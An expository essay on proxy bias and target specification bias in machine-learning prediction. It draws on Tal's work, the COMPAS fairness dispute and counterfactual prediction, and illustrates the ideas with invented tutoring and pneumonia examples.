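# Proxy Bias and Target Specification Bias in Machine Learning: What Better Labels Can and Cannot Fix

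## Labels, target variables and fairness in prediction

Hospitals, banks, courts and universities use machine-learning models to predict, for example, who will fall gravely ill, repay a loan or drop out. These models learn from records of past cases. Their predictions can mislead when what was recorded differs from what the person using the prediction wants to know, as two medical cases show.

Many US health programs have used models that predict patients' future medical costs to choose who receives extra care, on the assumption that the patients with the highest costs have the greatest needs. Black patients had lower costs than white patients with comparable needs because they had less access to care, so the models underestimated Black patients' needs.

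In the 1990s computer scientists trained models on records of which pneumonia patients had died, to help doctors decide whom to admit to hospital. One model predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma, most likely because doctors had treated those patients more intensively.

Cost and illness are different things. Death is the right kind of outcome to predict, and the deaths were counted correctly, but they occurred under unequal treatment, while a doctor deciding on admissions wants to know who would be most likely to die if everyone got the same care. In *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, the philosopher Eran Tal (2023) named this general fault target specification bias and argued that better records alone cannot remove it.

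### How a model learns from labels

These models are trained by supervised learning. *Algorithmic bias* (Fazelpour and Danks, 2021), a survey of the field, uses the running example of a university that wants to predict which students will succeed. The university starts with records of past students, each containing features and a label. The features are facts the university will also have about future students, such as school grades or choice of courses. The label is the recorded outcome that the model is trained to reproduce, which here might be whether the student finished the first year.

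A learning algorithm then adjusts a formula until its output for each past student comes close to that student's label. The textbook chapter *Classification* gives least squares as a simple example. If x is a student's features and y is the label (1 for yes, 0 for no), the algorithm looks for the scoring rule r that minimizes the sum of (r(x) − y)² over all past students. A threshold then turns the score r(x) into a yes or a no.

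With unlimited data, the best score under this rule is the share of people with features x whose label is yes. More records and better algorithms bring a model closer to that share, but not to anything else the university may have had in mind.

A model can do well on past students by memorizing them, so developers split the records. They fit the model on one part, the training set, and check its predictions against the labels they held back for the rest, the test set. This shows whether the patterns carry over to students outside the training set. But the test labels usually come from the same registrar, forms and years as the training labels.

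### What accuracy figures count

Suppose the test set holds 1,000 students and the label marks 100 of them as dropouts. The model flags 150 students, including 80 of those 100. Prediction and label agree for these 80 students and for the 830 who are neither flagged nor marked as dropouts, so the model's accuracy is 91%. That is only one percentage point higher than the accuracy of a model that flags nobody.

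Developers therefore report other figures as well. Sensitivity, or the true positive rate, is the share of labelled dropouts whom the model flags, here 80%; the remaining 20% is the false negative rate. Specificity is the share of other students whom it does not flag, here 830 out of 900, or about 92%, which makes the false positive rate about 8%. These four figures change with the threshold, but the area under the ROC curve (AUC) does not, because the curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen labelled dropout scores higher than a randomly chosen student without that label. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and an AUC of 1 is a perfect ranking.

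All of these figures depend only on the model's predictions and the labels. In a college admissions example from an online University of Washington lesson, a false positive is a student whom the model would admit but whom the historical data labels "deny". If the admissions office rejected that student unjustly, the model's prediction was right but still counts as an error.

Tal looked at recent medical applications and found that researchers consistently chose measures on which a model is fully accurate if and only if its output matches every label in the test set. Tal calls this the label-matching conception of accuracy. It suits developers who want to know whether a model has overfitted, but it suits doctors less well because they take their idea of accuracy from measurement, where a blood test with a systematic error is inaccurate even if its results are consistent.

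### What the university wanted to know

When a university wants to predict "student success", that is the target variable, the quantity the decision maker wants predicted, as they define it. Student success isn't recorded directly, so to train a model the university has to choose something recordable to stand in for it. This choice is called the operationalization. Fazelpour and Danks list grades, the respect of fellow students, the prestige of later employers and salary after graduation as candidates. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) gives the example of banks, which operationalize "creditworthiness" as the probability of a missed loan payment.

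Small differences between target variables can matter a good deal. If minority students face extra difficulties in their first year, a model that predicts first-year grades may steer places or financial aid away from them, whereas a model that predicts second-year grades would not.

Salary is a different kind of property from, say, intellectual growth. A label that differs in kind from its target is a proxy, and the systematic error that results is proxy bias. (Many authors use "proxy" more loosely, for any stand-in at all.)

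Suppose the university wants to predict which new students would fail first-year mathematics without help, so that it can offer them tutoring. It trains a model on past results, and some of those past students had tutors. A student who passed with a tutor is correctly labelled "pass", but the label doesn't show whether the student would have passed alone. Passing or failing alone is, for this student, a counterfactual outcome, meaning the outcome a person would have had under a stated treatment or decision, whether or not they received it. Poor preparation in mathematics is a confounder, a factor that affects both the treatment and the outcome. Poorly prepared students are more likely to get tutors and more likely to fail, which distorts any simple comparison of tutored with untutored students. Applicants whom the university rejected pose a similar difficulty, because it has no grades for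 them.

Clerical mistakes cause a different error. If the registrar enters some passes as fails, the actual labels differ from the intended labels, which are those the dataset would hold if it were representative and free of recording errors. Tal calls that gap label bias, though many computer scientists also use the term for proxy bias. Even if the registrar corrects every entry, the tutored student's "pass" will not show whether the student would pass without help, which is what the university wants to know. Target specification bias is the systematic error that arises because the target variable, as decision makers define it, differs from what even error-free labels record. Tal treats proxy bias as one case of it. The tutoring example is another case, called a same-kind gap because passing with help and passing without it are the same kind of property under different conditions.

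### Early work on the choice of target

Concern about what models predict reached a wide audience through law. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2014; published in the California Law Review in 2016) examined how US employment law would deal with models that discriminate without anyone intending it. The *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015), submitted to the federal agency that enforces that law, explained that an employer who wants "good" employees must first turn "good" into something measurable, and that each possible definition can affect protected groups differently.

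Passi and Barocas (2019) spent six months doing fieldwork with a corporate data science team. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, they reported that the staff repeatedly renegotiated what their models should predict and rarely considered ethics explicitly when doing so.

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) borrowed the vocabulary of the quantitative social sciences, where researchers have long treated things like socioeconomic status as unobservable constructs that they must infer from observable data. They argued that many of the harms attributed to algorithms result from mismatches between a construct and its operationalization.

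*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) continues this tradition by treating human labelling as a measurement with several sources of error, including ambiguous items, individual annotators' consistent habits and temporary lapses such as fatigue. Separating these sources helps a developer get labels closer to the intended ones, but it does not settle whether the intended label is the right thing to predict.

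### Two criteria of group fairness

Most tests of whether a model treats groups fairly compare statistics between them, and two such tests matter most for the choice of label.

Calibration across groups requires people with the same score to have the same average outcome, regardless of group. If 30 of every 100 men with a score of 0.3 drop out, 30 of every 100 women with that score should also drop out. A lecturer at Carnegie Mellon University considers this a low standard, which some systems still fail to meet. Equal error rates, or equalized odds, requires every group to have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. In *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, Benger and Ligett call these sufficiency and separation, respectively, and count them as two fundamental criteria of fair classification.

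The two criteria conflicted in a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores the risk that a US defendant will reoffend. As Jacobs and Wallach recount, journalists led by Julia Angwin showed that the tool wrongly scored Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants, and wrongly scored white defendants as low risk more often than Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that Black and white defendants who received high-risk scores were equally likely to reoffend.

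Both statements can be true at once. Suppose 50 of every 100 people in one group reoffend, and 20 of every 100 in another. A tool flags 50 people in the higher-rate group, 40 of them correctly, and 20 people in the lower-rate group, 16 of them correctly. In each group, 80% of those flagged reoffend, and the tool catches 80% of those who reoffend. But among people who do not reoffend, the tool flags 10 out of 50 in the higher-rate group and 4 out of 80 in the lower-rate group, which are false positive rates of 20% and 5%. When the underlying rates differ, no imperfect tool can equalize all three of these measures. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that the dispute was about values, and that the mathematics obscured this for the people most affected.

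A second difficulty remains whichever criterion is chosen. COMPAS defines recidivism as a new arrest within two years, but some arrests are mistaken and many crimes lead to no arrest. If the police arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct, part of the difference between "50 of every 100" and "20 of every 100" comes from policing. Developers normally compute both criteria against the arrest label, so neither separates that part from the rest.

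An invented example shows how completely a label can conceal bias. A university wants to find students who need help, and its label is whether a student came to the advice centre. It has 1,000 students living on campus and 1,000 commuters. In each group, 200 students came, and the model flags 200, of whom 160 came. Both groups therefore have the same sensitivity (80%), false positive rate (5%) and share of flags that match the label (80%), so the model passes all three fairness tests.

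Suppose 100 more commuters needed help but never came because the centre closed before they could get there, and the model flags none of them. The university is then finding 160 of its 300 commuters in need, or 53%, compared with 80% of the campus residents in need. The figures in the fairness audit do not change, but the label's error rate differs between the groups. A label's false negative rate is how often it is no when the true answer is yes, which here is a third for commuters and zero for residents. Its false positive rate is how often it is yes when the true answer is no.

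Passi and Barocas write that when training and test data share the same mislabelling, "there is simply no way to know when the model is making mistakes." This is true when only the labels are available. A separate measure of the target can help reveal those mistakes, and Jacobs and Wallach recommend making this comparison, but they warn that the separate measure must not share the labels' fault. For example, scores from another tool that relies on arrests would probably agree with COMPAS, but that agreement would not show that either tool is accurate.

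If the university surveyed all its commuters, it would find the 100 students it had missed and could retrain the model with assessed need as the label instead of visits to the advice centre. A survey would not provide a better label for the students who passed mathematics with a tutor, because it cannot record how they would have done without the tutor.

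## The distinction between proxy bias and target specification bias

Asking the commuters would correct their labels, but no survey can correct the tutored student's label. Tal explains this difference by separating the steps between what a decision maker wants to know and what a database contains, because a different error can enter at each step.

### From the target variable down to the record

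The idea comes from measurement. Scientists define the kilogram in terms of the Planck constant, the speed of light and a frequency of the cesium atom. A kitchen scale that measured flour directly against that definition would cost far too much, so manufacturers calibrate their scales to a standard metal weight, which is linked to the definition by a long series of approximations. Tal calls such a series a chain of operationalizations. It works when people know well enough how each link relates to the next, even though no two links are the same quantity.

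The dataset for a tool that predicts cancer from photographs of skin lesions has a similar chain. The target variable is at the top. On Tal's reading, it is the diagnosis a patient with given features would receive if diagnosis worked equally well for Black and white patients. The intended label comes next, and is the diagnosis such patients actually receive, in a representative dataset without errors. The actual label is a level below, and is a biopsy result for each patient the researchers managed to include. The entries in the file are at the bottom.

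| Error | Where it arises | Example | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition error | Between the actual label and the entry in the file | A clerk enters a positive biopsy as negative, or enters one patient twice | Checking the files |
| Label bias | Between the intended label and the actual label | The biopsy misses a cancer, or the sample has far more men than the population it should represent | Better tests and better sampling |
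| Target specification bias | Between the target variable and the intended label | Clinics diagnose Black patients at a later stage, so the data contain few of their early cancers | Evidence and assumptions about how actual diagnosis differs from equal diagnosis |

In the last row, every biopsy may be correct, and the dataset may faithfully represent what American clinics do. The trouble is that doctors want to predict cancer, and what clinics do is only a partial guide to it. (The study that Tal cites on late diagnosis concerned mycosis fungoides, a lymphoma of the skin, so its figures may not carry over to commoner skin cancers.)

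Tal recommends that designers ask what their labels reflect, what the labels are supposed to reflect, and how that differs from the target as the people affected by the decision define it. Machine-learning researchers already work on the first two questions. Tal suspects that they seldom ask the third because they assume the intended label and the target are the same.

### What remains once the proxy is gone

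Proxy bias also arises at the top of the chain. When a health program trains a model on cost, its accountants may have recorded every dollar correctly, but the people running the program want to know about illness. Proxy bias is therefore the clearest case of target specification bias.

Suppose the program now replaces cost with a good measure of how ill each patient became. The label and the target are now the same kind of property, since both describe illness. But how ill the patients became depended partly on the care they received, and the people running the program may want to know how ill they would have become under some other, specified care. This difference between illness under actual care and illness under the specified care also existed when cost was the label, and replacing cost does not remove it.

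Three years before Tal's paper, Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, described both problems without separating them. One example is medical futility, the judgment that further treatment of a patient in intensive care is pointless. A model trained on data from many hospitals may assign a higher risk of death to the types of patients seen at less aggressive or lower-quality hospitals. Doctors who trust the model might then withdraw care from such patients earlier, and the resulting deaths would seem to confirm its predictions. They called observed mortality "an imperfect proxy for mortality under ideal care".

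Paulus and Kent class this as label bias. In discussing remedies, they treat any stand-in outcome as a source of the same bias and advise picking a better label, with the cost-based health model as their success story. That advice makes sense for cost, because someone can find out how ill the patients are. It is hard to see how it would apply to futility, because no hospital has a record of how a patient would have fared under ideal care that the patient never received. Tal cites their paper to support the claim that better labels cannot completely solve target specification bias, which is a stronger conclusion than the one they drew.

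### Why a better label does not close the same-kind gap

Tal uses a causal model with three parts: a patient's features, the care the patient receives and the outcome. The features affect the outcome directly. They also affect it indirectly, because doctors treat different patients differently and the care affects the outcome. A model that accurately predicts actual outcomes has to account for both effects. A doctor choosing a treatment wants to know how different patients would respond to the same care, which requires removing the indirect effect.

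Suppose, in the tutoring example, that 40% of students who arrive without calculus would fail mathematics without a tutor and 10% would fail with one. If 90% of them have tutors, 13% fail. Among students who arrive with calculus, suppose that 15% would fail without a tutor and 5% with one. If only 10% of them have tutors, 14% fail. A model trained on flawless records will therefore rate the students with calculus as slightly more likely to fail, even though the students without calculus would fail at more than two and a half times their rate if nobody had a tutor.

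Tal argues over several pages that better labels cannot fix this. The version below weakens one premise, for reasons that follow.

1. The decision maker defines the target under stated conditions, such as every student taking the exam without a tutor.
2. Those conditions did not hold for at least some of the people in the records.
3. A label, however carefully someone collects it, records what happened to a person under the conditions that did hold.
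4. So for those people, no label contains the value of the target.
5. The conditions that held depended on people's features and affected their outcomes, so what happened can differ systematically from what would have happened under the stated conditions.
6. Anyone who wants to know the target must therefore infer it from what did happen, using assumptions about how the two sets of conditions differ.
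7. Better labels alone cannot supply those assumptions, so they cannot close the gap.

Tal holds a stronger version of the second premise, that the conditions in a target's definition are never fulfilled. This is true of an ideal such as a health system with no inequality, but it is too strong for many practical targets. One in ten of the students without calculus had no tutor, and for them the recorded result is the target. The university could find that 40% of these students failed and apply that figure to the rest. But it would be assuming that the untutored students resemble the tutored ones, and they may have gone without tutors because they were more confident. The weaker premise still leads to the conclusion, because even here the label needs an assumption.

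The university could learn more by experiment, withholding tutors from a random group to see how such students do without them. Tal accepts that decision makers can sometimes remove a confounder directly, but notes that they may have no right to. In the pneumonia case, removing the confounder would have meant denying asthmatic patients the special treatment they needed.

General philosophy of science supports the sixth premise. In *The Immortal Science of ML*, Andrews (2025) argues against the belief that machine learning can draw conclusions from data without theory. The argument rests partly on the no free lunch theorems, which show that no learning rule can work in every possible world on data alone. This limit applies equally to ordinary prediction, which has to assume that future students will resemble past ones. But a developer can check ordinary predictions against next year's results,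 whereas those results will not show how the tutored students would have done without tutoring.

One could object that machine learning was not designed to predict counterfactual worlds, and that a model that fits the real one should be called accurate. Tal replies that this confuses the intended label with the target variable. Whether the reply succeeds depends on what the model is used for. An insurer setting aside money for next year's claims needs to predict what patients will cost under the care they will actually get, so the intended label is the target variable. A doctor using the same records to decide whom to admit needs to predict how patients would fare if they were not admitted, so the label and the target differ.

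### Why the usual checks miss the error

Records of another thousand students from the same university would only bring the model's estimates closer to 13% and 14%. In a summary of the paper, Tal claims that target specification bias tends to become more pronounced as data improve. This happens here because the tutors did lower the failure rate, and that effect is clearer in cleaner records.

Changing the label doesn't help either if the new label comes from the same conditions. Exam marks and records of who returned for a second year would both reflect the tutoring. A generic fairness test wouldn't detect the problem. The model predicts that 13% of the students without calculus will fail, and 13% of them do, so its calibration is perfect. A constraint that equalized false negative rates would count errors against the same results, but the university would want to equalize the rates defined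 for students without tutors.

Tal compares this with systematic error in an instrument, which stays the same no matter how often someone repeats the measurement. To detect the error, scientists need a theory of the instrument, another kind of measurement, or an established standard for comparison.

Using the model reveals the error only in some cases. *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* (Zezulka and Genin, 2025), which takes the pneumonia example from Tal, explains why. If a hospital sent asthmatic patients home because a model rated them low-risk, more of them would die than the model predicted, and the staff would see that something was wrong. But suppose an employment office withholds training from workers whom a model rates as likely to stay unemployed. Without training they do stay unemployed, so the predictions keep matching the labels, and the office may conclude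 that nothing could have helped them.

Making the model easier to read helps, but it is not enough. In the pneumonia case, a model made of readable rules exposed the odd link between asthma and survival. The rule was true of the records, and it took doctors who knew how hospitals treat asthmatics to recognize that it was useless for deciding admissions. Tal warns against blaming the fault on a lack of transparency, because readable and unreadable models can both have it. Tal also recommends statistical tools for causal inference, such as Bayesian networks, combined with clinical judgment about which of the resulting counterfactuals matter.

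### The comparison with atomic clocks

Tal's positive proposal comes from metrology, the science of measurement. Metrology is a natural place to look for standards because researchers increasingly use learned models as measuring instruments and not only to predict existing labels, as Žliobaitė (2026) observes in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*.

The second is internationally defined as the duration of 9,192,631,770 periods of a particular radiation from a cesium-133 atom. The atom has to be undisturbed, with no magnetic or gravitational fields, no heat radiation and no other atoms interacting with it. No laboratory can produce such an atom. Instead, laboratories have more than a dozen very good clocks, called primary frequency standards, which approximate these conditions in different ways and tick at very slightly different rates.

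Metrologists build a detailed model of each of these clocks and use it to estimate how far the clock departs from the definition, rather than declaring one clock correct. For instance, they correct for interactions between atoms by running the clock at several densities of cesium and calculating what its frequency would be at zero density. In the simplest case, theory implies that the shift in frequency is proportional to density. If the frequency is f₁ at full density and f₂ at half density, the frequency at zero density is then 2f₂ − f₁. Metrologists infer this frequency from the theory and the two readings rather than observing it, and they include the uncertainty of the calculation in the clock's stated uncertainty.

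A laboratory that calibrates an ordinary clock against a primary standard also includes the standard's estimated bias and uncertainty in its assessment. If it measured only how well the two agree, the ordinary clock would inherit the standard's faults. Accounting for these errors is why clocks calibrated in different countries give consistent times even though the raw rates of their standards disagree.

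Tal wants developers to report the accuracy of medical prediction tools in the same way, against the target as decision makers define it and with a margin of uncertainty. In the tutoring example, a university would report more than how well the model reproduces last year's results. It might report that an estimated 40% of students without calculus would fail without tutoring, and that the true figure could be between 30% and 50%, depending on how closely the untutored students resemble the others. Tal concedes that methods for producing such reports are still at an early stage in machine learning.

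According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), accuracy on shared test sets has become the dominant way to evaluate models. The classic example is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on which current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy. Judging models by how well they match the labels does little harm there, because people want to know which digit someone wrote, and the label records exactly that. It causes problems when researchers evaluate models for hospitals the same way.

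Tal lists several differences between clocks and machine-learning models, among them that a machine-learning model is a model of the data and not of the process that produced the data. This difference weakens the analogy more than Tal's list suggests. Metrologists can correct a clock because they have a theory of the clock and have tested it by experiment, varying the density and observing the effect. Nobody has a comparably tested theory of how a hospital decides whom to treat intensively, and a hospital can't vary those decisions at will to develop one. The correction may also be much larger than a clock's. In the tutoring example, the recorded failure rate is 13% and the target is 40%, so the answer depends far more on the assumptions than a good clock's does.

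"The same quality of care" also lacks an agreed definition like the one metrologists everywhere use for the second, so two hospitals could each report accuracy against it and mean different things. The comparison with clocks does show that scientists can treat an unattainable condition as a serious standard of accuracy. It gives much less reason to expect that hospitals will come as close to their standard as metrologists do to theirs.

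### Must fairness cost accuracy?

Many computer scientists think that fairness and accuracy trade off against each other. A developer who adds a fairness constraint to a model usually finds that its predictions match fewer labels, and reports the difference as the accuracy lost by making the model fairer.

Tal replies that whether fairness reduces accuracy depends on the benchmark. If a developer corrected the pneumonia model so that asthmatic patients got priority, its predictions would fit the recorded deaths less well but come closer to what the doctors wanted to know, and beds would go to patients who needed them. Measured against that target, the correction would improve both accuracy and fairness.

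One could object that Tal simply redefines accuracy, and the paper partly supports this objection. Tal writes that fairness criteria become part of the accuracy benchmark once they are included in the definition of the target. Those criteria then can't conflict with accuracy, but only because the definition rules it out. For example, a university could include equal pass rates in its target and then call any model that predicts equal pass rates accurate.

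This objection does not apply to the pneumonia case. Doctors deciding on admissions had a medical reason, independent of fairness, to ask about risk under a stated treatment, and anyone could observe the consequences of the answer if the hospital started sending asthmatics home. When a fairness condition is added to the target without such an independent reason, the claim that it does not reduce accuracy is trivially true.

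Some mathematical results also support Tal's view. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (2023) studies counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person's prediction would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. Its first theorem gives conditions under which the trade-off with accuracy disappears when the aim is accuracy in an unbiased population rather than in the biased data. The paper also matches common fairness criteria to particular faults in the data. For measurement error, the matching criterion is demographic parity, meaning equal rates of positive predictions in each group. If the label influenced who got into the dataset, it is equalized odds, and if the predictors did, it is calibration.

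This fits well with Tal's doubts about generic fairness criteria, because a developer has to know how the data went wrong before choosing one. But the support is conditional, because the theory covers only purely spurious associations, and the authors leave extending it to future work. They illustrate their results by adding biases for a simulated group to a standard income dataset.

*The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI* (Cofone, 2025), a conference draft by a legal scholar, reaches a similar conclusion through an argument about proxies. If a court requires a model trained on arrests to be fair, the model may become less accurate at predicting arrests but more accurate at predicting crime. Cofone argues that the trade-off is real only when the fairness criterion does not itself refer to accuracy, the label closely tracks what the model is meant to predict, and the label is unbiased.

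The first of these conditions exempts too many criteria. A developer can equalize two groups' error rates by making the predictions for one group worse, which lowers overall accuracy. Yet Cofone counts equalized odds as a criterion with accuracy built in, so that it can be satisfied without losing accuracy.

Cofone uses skin cancer as an example of a genuine trade-off. Cofone argues that the labels are unbiased because a biopsy establishes an objective biological fact, and that forcing a model to find cancer equally often in light and dark skin would lead to missed cancers and needless biopsies. Tal uses the same disease to illustrate biased data. The two readings are compatible because Cofone considers whether each biopsied lesion has the right label, while Tal considers which lesions reached a pathologist and how early. Cofone also allows that the conclusion would change if most of the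 images showed light skin. Demographic parity would be a poor remedy for Tal's problem, since equalizing the number of positive predictions doesn't teach a model what early cancer looks like on dark skin.

A trade-off between fairness and accuracy can remain even when accuracy means agreement with the target. If two groups would have different rates of a disease under equal care, requiring equal rates of positive predictions will still reduce accuracy. Tal shows that lower agreement with the labels does not prove that accuracy against the target has fallen.

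### How sharp is the distinction?

Tal gives examples but no rule for deciding when a label and its target are the same kind of property. Cost and illness are clearly different kinds, and death under one treatment is clearly the same kind as death under another, but skin cancer is harder to classify. Tal first describes the target as the occurrence of cancer, which is a state of the patient's tissue. A few lines later, he describes it as the diagnosis the patient would have received under equally reliable practice, which is an event in a clinic. The first target is a different kind of property from a recorded diagnosis and the second is the same kind, even though the doctor's question hasn't changed.

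The same redescription works for other proxies. Arrest differs in kind from reoffending, but not from "arrest if the police caught every offender". Paulus and Kent give the example of thyroid and breast cancer, whose recorded rates are higher in affluent communities because people there get more tests. One could call a diagnosis either a proxy for the disease or the right kind of outcome under the wrong testing conditions.

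Tal anticipates part of this and allows that someone could call every operationalization a proxy, but replies that such broad usage would obscure the particular difficulties proxies cause and the special solutions available for them. This practical defence suggests a more practical test, which is to ask whether anyone could have recorded the target for these people, given what actually happened to them. When cost stands in for illness, the answer is yes, because a doctor could have examined the patients. The answer is also yes, at least in principle, for undetected thyroid cancer, because everyone could have been tested. It is no for the result a tutored student would have had without a tutor. This test doesn't always sort cases the way "kind of property" does, but it shows whether more money and effort could produce a better label, which is what matters for the remedy.

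Target specification bias is similarly hard to separate from label bias. Tal counts a sample with too many men as label bias, but treats the shortage of early cancers in Black patients as target specification bias, although in both cases the data contain too few of some group. The classification depends on which population the dataset is meant to represent. If it is everyone with skin cancer, the missing early cases are a sampling fault. If it is the patients whom clinics diagnose, the sample is representative, and the fault lies in using it to predict cancer. The distinction may be partly a matter of wording, but it matters when researchers try to fix the data. They can usually correct a shortage of women by recruiting more women, whereas recruiting more Black patients from the same clinics will mostly add more late diagnoses.

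The distinction between proxy bias and target specification bias may not seem new to statisticians, who have long separated the estimand, the quantity a study sets out to learn, from the data and method used to estimate it. *The ideal trial* (2024) applies this separation to medical studies that use existing records to imitate a randomized trial. It advises researchers to describe the trial that would answer their question perfectly and to distinguish it from the trial their records allow them to imitate. Patients who stop taking a drug, or whose outcomes go missing, can cause bias even when the imitation is otherwise correct. *The Statistical Compass* (2026), a set of teaching materials, has students define a target under one probability distribution, then state an assumption that would let them express it in terms of the distribution their observations come from. In another exercise, students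 compare a model's accuracy on a benchmark with the target that matters when people use the model.

Tal's central idea is not new, since a target variable defined under counterfactual conditions is an estimand. Tal adds a point about how doctors interpret reported accuracy. Statisticians use estimands to plan and interpret studies, but a developer can report an AUC to a hospital without naming one. Tal argues that doctors will assume the AUC measures how accurately the model predicts what they care about, so the developer should either report that accuracy or warn them that the AUC doesn't measure it.

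### Who chooses the counterfactual?

If accuracy depends on the target, whoever defines the target decides which models count as accurate. Tal acknowledges that patients, doctors, administrators, insurers and policymakers may define the same target in conflicting ways, and calls for inclusive consultation about the prediction's aims. Some counterfactuals are easy to dismiss. For example, it would make little sense to allocate care to children with asthma according to the diagnosis they would have received as adults. But the paper gives no procedure for resolving cases where reasonable people disagree.

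A distinction from Paulus and Kent helps to predict when people will disagree about how to define the target. They call a prediction polar if one end of the scale is always better for the person concerned, as when a hospital uses it to ration intensive care. Patients competing for a bed each have an interest in how the hospital defines need. When a patient is choosing between two treatments, the prediction isn't polar. Doctor and patient both want the best estimate, so they have little to disagree about. Paulus and Kent want patients, doctors, payers, and legal and ethical experts to have a say, but they leave open what happens if these groups disagree.

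Tal says that the doctors in the example wanted to know each patient's risk of death if everyone received the same quality of care. Zezulka and Genin object in a footnote that a doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know how that person would do as an outpatient, so an estimate of the risk under ideal treatment would not help. This is a fair criticism of the phrase "the same quality of care", which does not specify what the care is. It is less fair as a criticism of the whole paper, because Tal also says that doctors may want to compare a patient's outcomes under several treatments, or under none.

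The choice of target can change who gets help. Suppose a health program is looking for patients who will fall gravely ill without extra support, some of them because their ordinary care is poor. If the program predicts illness as though everyone received equally good care, its estimates leave out this source of need and it may miss those patients. It will find them if it predicts illness under the care they will get without the program. Read literally, Tal's advice to define the target without confounders would favour the equal-care target, which is the wrong one here.

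Zezulka and Genin have a more systematic answer. They study cases in which an institution uses predictions to allocate something, such as hospital beds or job training. Let D be 1 if a person receives the thing and 0 if not, and let Y¹ and Y⁰ be the person's outcomes in the two cases. The outcome that ends up in the records is then

Y = Y¹D + Y⁰(1 − D).

An ordinary model predicts the observed outcome, Y, so it partly predicts what the institution will do. One objection is that this makes its output poorly suited to someone who has yet to decide. "This patient is high risk" could mean that the patient is at high risk unless the doctor intervenes, or that the risk is high whatever the doctor does. The model supports only the claim that the patient is at high risk if the hospital proceeds as usual. A doctor deciding whether to admit the patient has good reason to ask why the prediction includes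 a guess about what the hospital will do.

The proposed remedy is to report both Y⁰, the outcome without a tutor, and Y¹, the outcome with one. Among students without calculus, 40% would fail without a tutor and 10% with one, compared with 15% and 5% of the other students. Suppose there is also a third group, students who have been away from mathematics for years, of whom 60% would fail without a tutor and 55% with one. A dean who wants to help the students in greatest difficulty will choose this last group. A dean who wants to prevent the most failures will choose the students without calculus, since tutoring 100 of them prevents 30 failures, compared with 5 in the last group. Reporting both figures lets each dean see the disadvantages of the other's policy.

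This is why they argue that predictions used in public decisions should be of counterfactual outcomes. Such predictions can serve as public reasons, by which they mean considerations that people with different values can all accept as relevant. They contrast these predictions with methods that build a particular goal into the model and output only a list of people to help, which is of no use to anyone who rejects the goal.

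Zezulka and Genin had earlier used Swiss administrative records to estimate how unemployed people would fare with and without job training. They found that giving places to those at highest risk would narrow the gap between men's and women's chances of finding work without raising overall unemployment, because training helped high-risk workers more. People concerned with need and those concerned with efficiency could therefore have supported the same policy. This agreement was fortunate. Zezulka and Genin note that trial data from other programs often show no consistent relationship between a person's risk and how much help benefits them.

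Reporting several outcomes makes the choice of counterfactual less critical, because nobody has to pick a single target in advance. Someone still has to decide which options to include, and a university that never considers longer opening hours at the advice centre will get no estimate of what they would achieve. Someone also has to choose the outcome Y. If the employment office measures success by whether people have any job after a year, but the workers care about lasting or better-paid jobs, then both figures have the same proxy problem.

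According to Zezulka and Genin, Thomas Grote and Oliver Buchholz argue that public health agencies should use ordinary forecasts instead of counterfactual predictions because counterfactual predictions are so hard to make. Zezulka and Genin agree that forecasts are enough for some decisions. For example, a weather forecast helps people decide whether to carry an umbrella because carrying one does not change the weather. They leave open how often decisions about people are like this.

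Their own proposal needs estimates of outcomes that the records lack for most people. They point to recent statistical methods that can produce such estimates for individuals, but acknowledge that these methods rest on assumptions that someone must defend in each case. Typically, the assumption is that the analyst has data on every confounder.

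## What the mathematics shows about perfect labels

Two small examples can separate the errors that better labels remove from those that need assumptions of this kind.

### Two errors that add up

Zezulka and Genin's formula gives each person two outcomes, one under each decision. A pneumonia patient, for example, has one true outcome under standard care and another in intensive care. If the records may be wrong, each true outcome also needs a separate label, which is what the record would show if the patient received that care. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, write Y\*₀ and Y\*₁ for the true outcomes without and with treatment, and Y₀ and Y₁ for the labels. The database contains only one of these four quantities, the label under the care the patient received.

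Suppose doctors want to know how likely patients with certain features are to die under standard care. A model trained on the database learns how often the label for such patients is "died". The difference between the two is a sum:

recorded rate − target = (recorded rate − true rate under actual care) + (true rate under actual care − true rate under standard care)

The first bracket is the error in the labels, which for a label such as cost is the proxy error. The second bracket is the same-kind gap, which does not contain the label. A hospital that perfects its labels therefore reduces the first bracket to zero but does not change the second. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) divides the problem into five sources of target variable bias, but the argument here needs only these two terms.

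The following example is invented. It has a same-kind gap and no label error, because every death record is correct.

| | Asthmatics | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Would die under standard care (the target) | 20% | 10% |
| Would die in intensive care | 5% | 4% |
| Doctors send to intensive care | 90% | 10% |
| Die, according to the records | 6.5% | 9.4% |

The recorded rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5% for asthmatics and 0.1 × 4% + 0.9 × 10% = 9.4% for other patients. The order of the groups is reversed even though the records are flawless, as in the tutoring example.

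A second invented example has proxy error but no same-kind gap. A health program wants to predict who will fall seriously ill, and its label is whether a patient ran up a high medical bill. Everyone receives standard care. The label's false positive rate is 10% in both groups, meaning that 10% of patients who stay well run up a high bill. Patients in the first group have trouble getting to a doctor, and 70% of those who fall ill never run up a high bill. This false negative rate is 30% in the second group. The true risk is 20% in the first group and 10% in the second, but the recorded rates are 0.3 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 14% in the first and 0.7 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 16% in the second.

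The order is wrong again, but this time the program can fix it by examining the patients, because a label that records who was actually ill would show 20% and 10%. The hospital would still get 6.5% and 9.4% even if it re-examined every death certificate.

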